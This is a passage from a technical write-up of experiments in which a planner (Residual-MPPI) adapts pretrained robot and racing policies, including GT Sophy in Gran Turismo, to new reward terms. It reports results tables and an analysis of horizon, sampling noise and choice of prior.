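The experiments used four simulated robots. Under the new rewards, HalfCheetah had to keep a hind-leg joint straight, Swimmer had to limit the angle of a joint, Hopper had to jump higher, and Ant had to move sideways as well as forwards. The table gives the total reward across the old and new tasks, averaged over 500 episodes. Two of the planners have full access to both rewards, but only one of them uses the prior's proposals.

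| Robot | Prior alone | Full reward, no prior | Full reward, prior's proposals | Residual-MPPI | Policy retrained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,001 | −3,595 | 1,850 | 1,936 | 2,150 |
| Swimmer | −245 | −1,687 | −149 | −60 | −4 |
| Hopper | 7,253 | 21 | 6,121 | 7,363 | 7,825 |
| Ant | 6,334 | −2,768 | 5,161 | 6,847 | 7,409 |

The new objective clearly changed the behaviour. Residual-MPPI achieved 81% of retraining's gain on HalfCheetah and 77% on Swimmer, but only 48% on Ant and 19% on Hopper. Sampling around the prior's actions mattered even more. With the same reward, the planner without a prior did far worse than the one that sampled this way, and worse than the prior alone on every robot.

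On Hopper and Ant, planning for the full reward around the prior's actions also did worse than following the prior. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the short horizon of eight steps for Hopper and five for Ant. Adding the old value function as a terminal value recovered most of the lost reward on Hopper and more than all of it on Ant, but it also moved behaviour back towards the old objective. Ant's sideways speed was then only 0.21, compared with 0.16 for the prior and 0.86 for Residual-MPPI.

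Another version of the planner dropped the log-probability and maximized only the new reward, while still sampling around the prior's actions. Ant then moved sideways at 1.01, compared with 4.31 for the retrained policy, which also had to run forwards. Part of this gap comes from how little the planner can change the prior's actions. At every decision, it starts from those actions and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, on controls that range from −1 to 1. With 5,000 samples, a control can move only about 0.02 from the prior's value. The short horizon and the learned model's errors may also account for some of the gap.

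More noise widens the candidate set, but it didn't always help. Too little noise kept the planner from finding better actions on Swimmer, while a small amount made Hopper more stable. Beyond a certain number, drawing more samples generally made little difference, but it lowered the scores on Hopper and Ant for the planner that had access to the full reward and sampled around the prior.

Wang and colleagues also changed the prior and kept the objective. They trained new priors to imitate the original ones. On HalfCheetah, the new prior earned almost as much reward on the old task (2,289 compared with 2,450), but it bent the hind-leg joint much further. The old task didn't penalize the extra bending because it didn't reward a straight joint.

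| HalfCheetah's prior | Average joint angle, prior alone | Average joint angle, Residual-MPPI | Total reward, Residual-MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old reward | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1,936 |
| Trained by imitation | 0.33 | 0.28 | −415 |

Under the same added reward, the planner nearly straightened the joint with one prior and barely moved it with the other. Much better behaviour was possible, since further training of the imitator produced a policy that reached an angle of 0.03 and a total reward of 2,112. Two priors that perform similarly on the old objective can therefore lead to very different behaviour when the objective changes.

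The most demanding test used GT Sophy, a racing agent that had beaten top human players of the video game Gran Turismo Sport. The agent often cut across the grass, and Wang and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the course.

| Driver | Lap time | Off-course steps per lap |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy alone | 117.8 seconds | 93.1 |
| Residual-MPPI | 123.3 seconds | 9.0 |
| Residual-MPPI, model updated with its own laps | 122.9 seconds | 4.4 |
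| Policy trained further on 80,000 laps | 130.0 seconds | 0.9 |

The planner removed 95% of the off-course steps and added about five seconds to each lap. It needed around 2,100 laps of data to learn its model. Without the prior's log-probability in the score, the car could not complete a lap, because nothing else in the score rewarded racing and standing still would have satisfied the penalty. The planner therefore needed the prior in the score as well as in the proposals to keep the champion's skill.

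Some off-course steps remained even with a penalty coefficient of one million. Updating the model halved their number, so prediction errors caused at least some of them. The planner's 1.5-second horizon and its narrow sampling around GT Sophy's actions could explain others, since a car that enters a corner too fast may have no good option left.

In *Model-Based Offline Planning*, the policy prior imitates recorded behaviour. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold gave the planner constraints that the recorded policy had not tried to satisfy. A simulated walker then satisfied its constraint nearly 80% of the time while keeping a reward of 730. The planner can evidently pursue a goal its prior was not trained for, but the figures don't show whether the remaining violations occurred because the prior failed to propose suitable actions, the model made errors, or the old reward still carried weight.

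None of these experiments measures the shortfall directly, because none compares the planner's candidates with the best plan under the new objective. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to make that comparison. A researcher could train three priors, one to win, one to lose and one to imitate casual players, then run the same search with each, with the objective of losing as often as possible. If the search used exact values instead of a learned value function, any remaining shortfall would come from the prior and the search budget.
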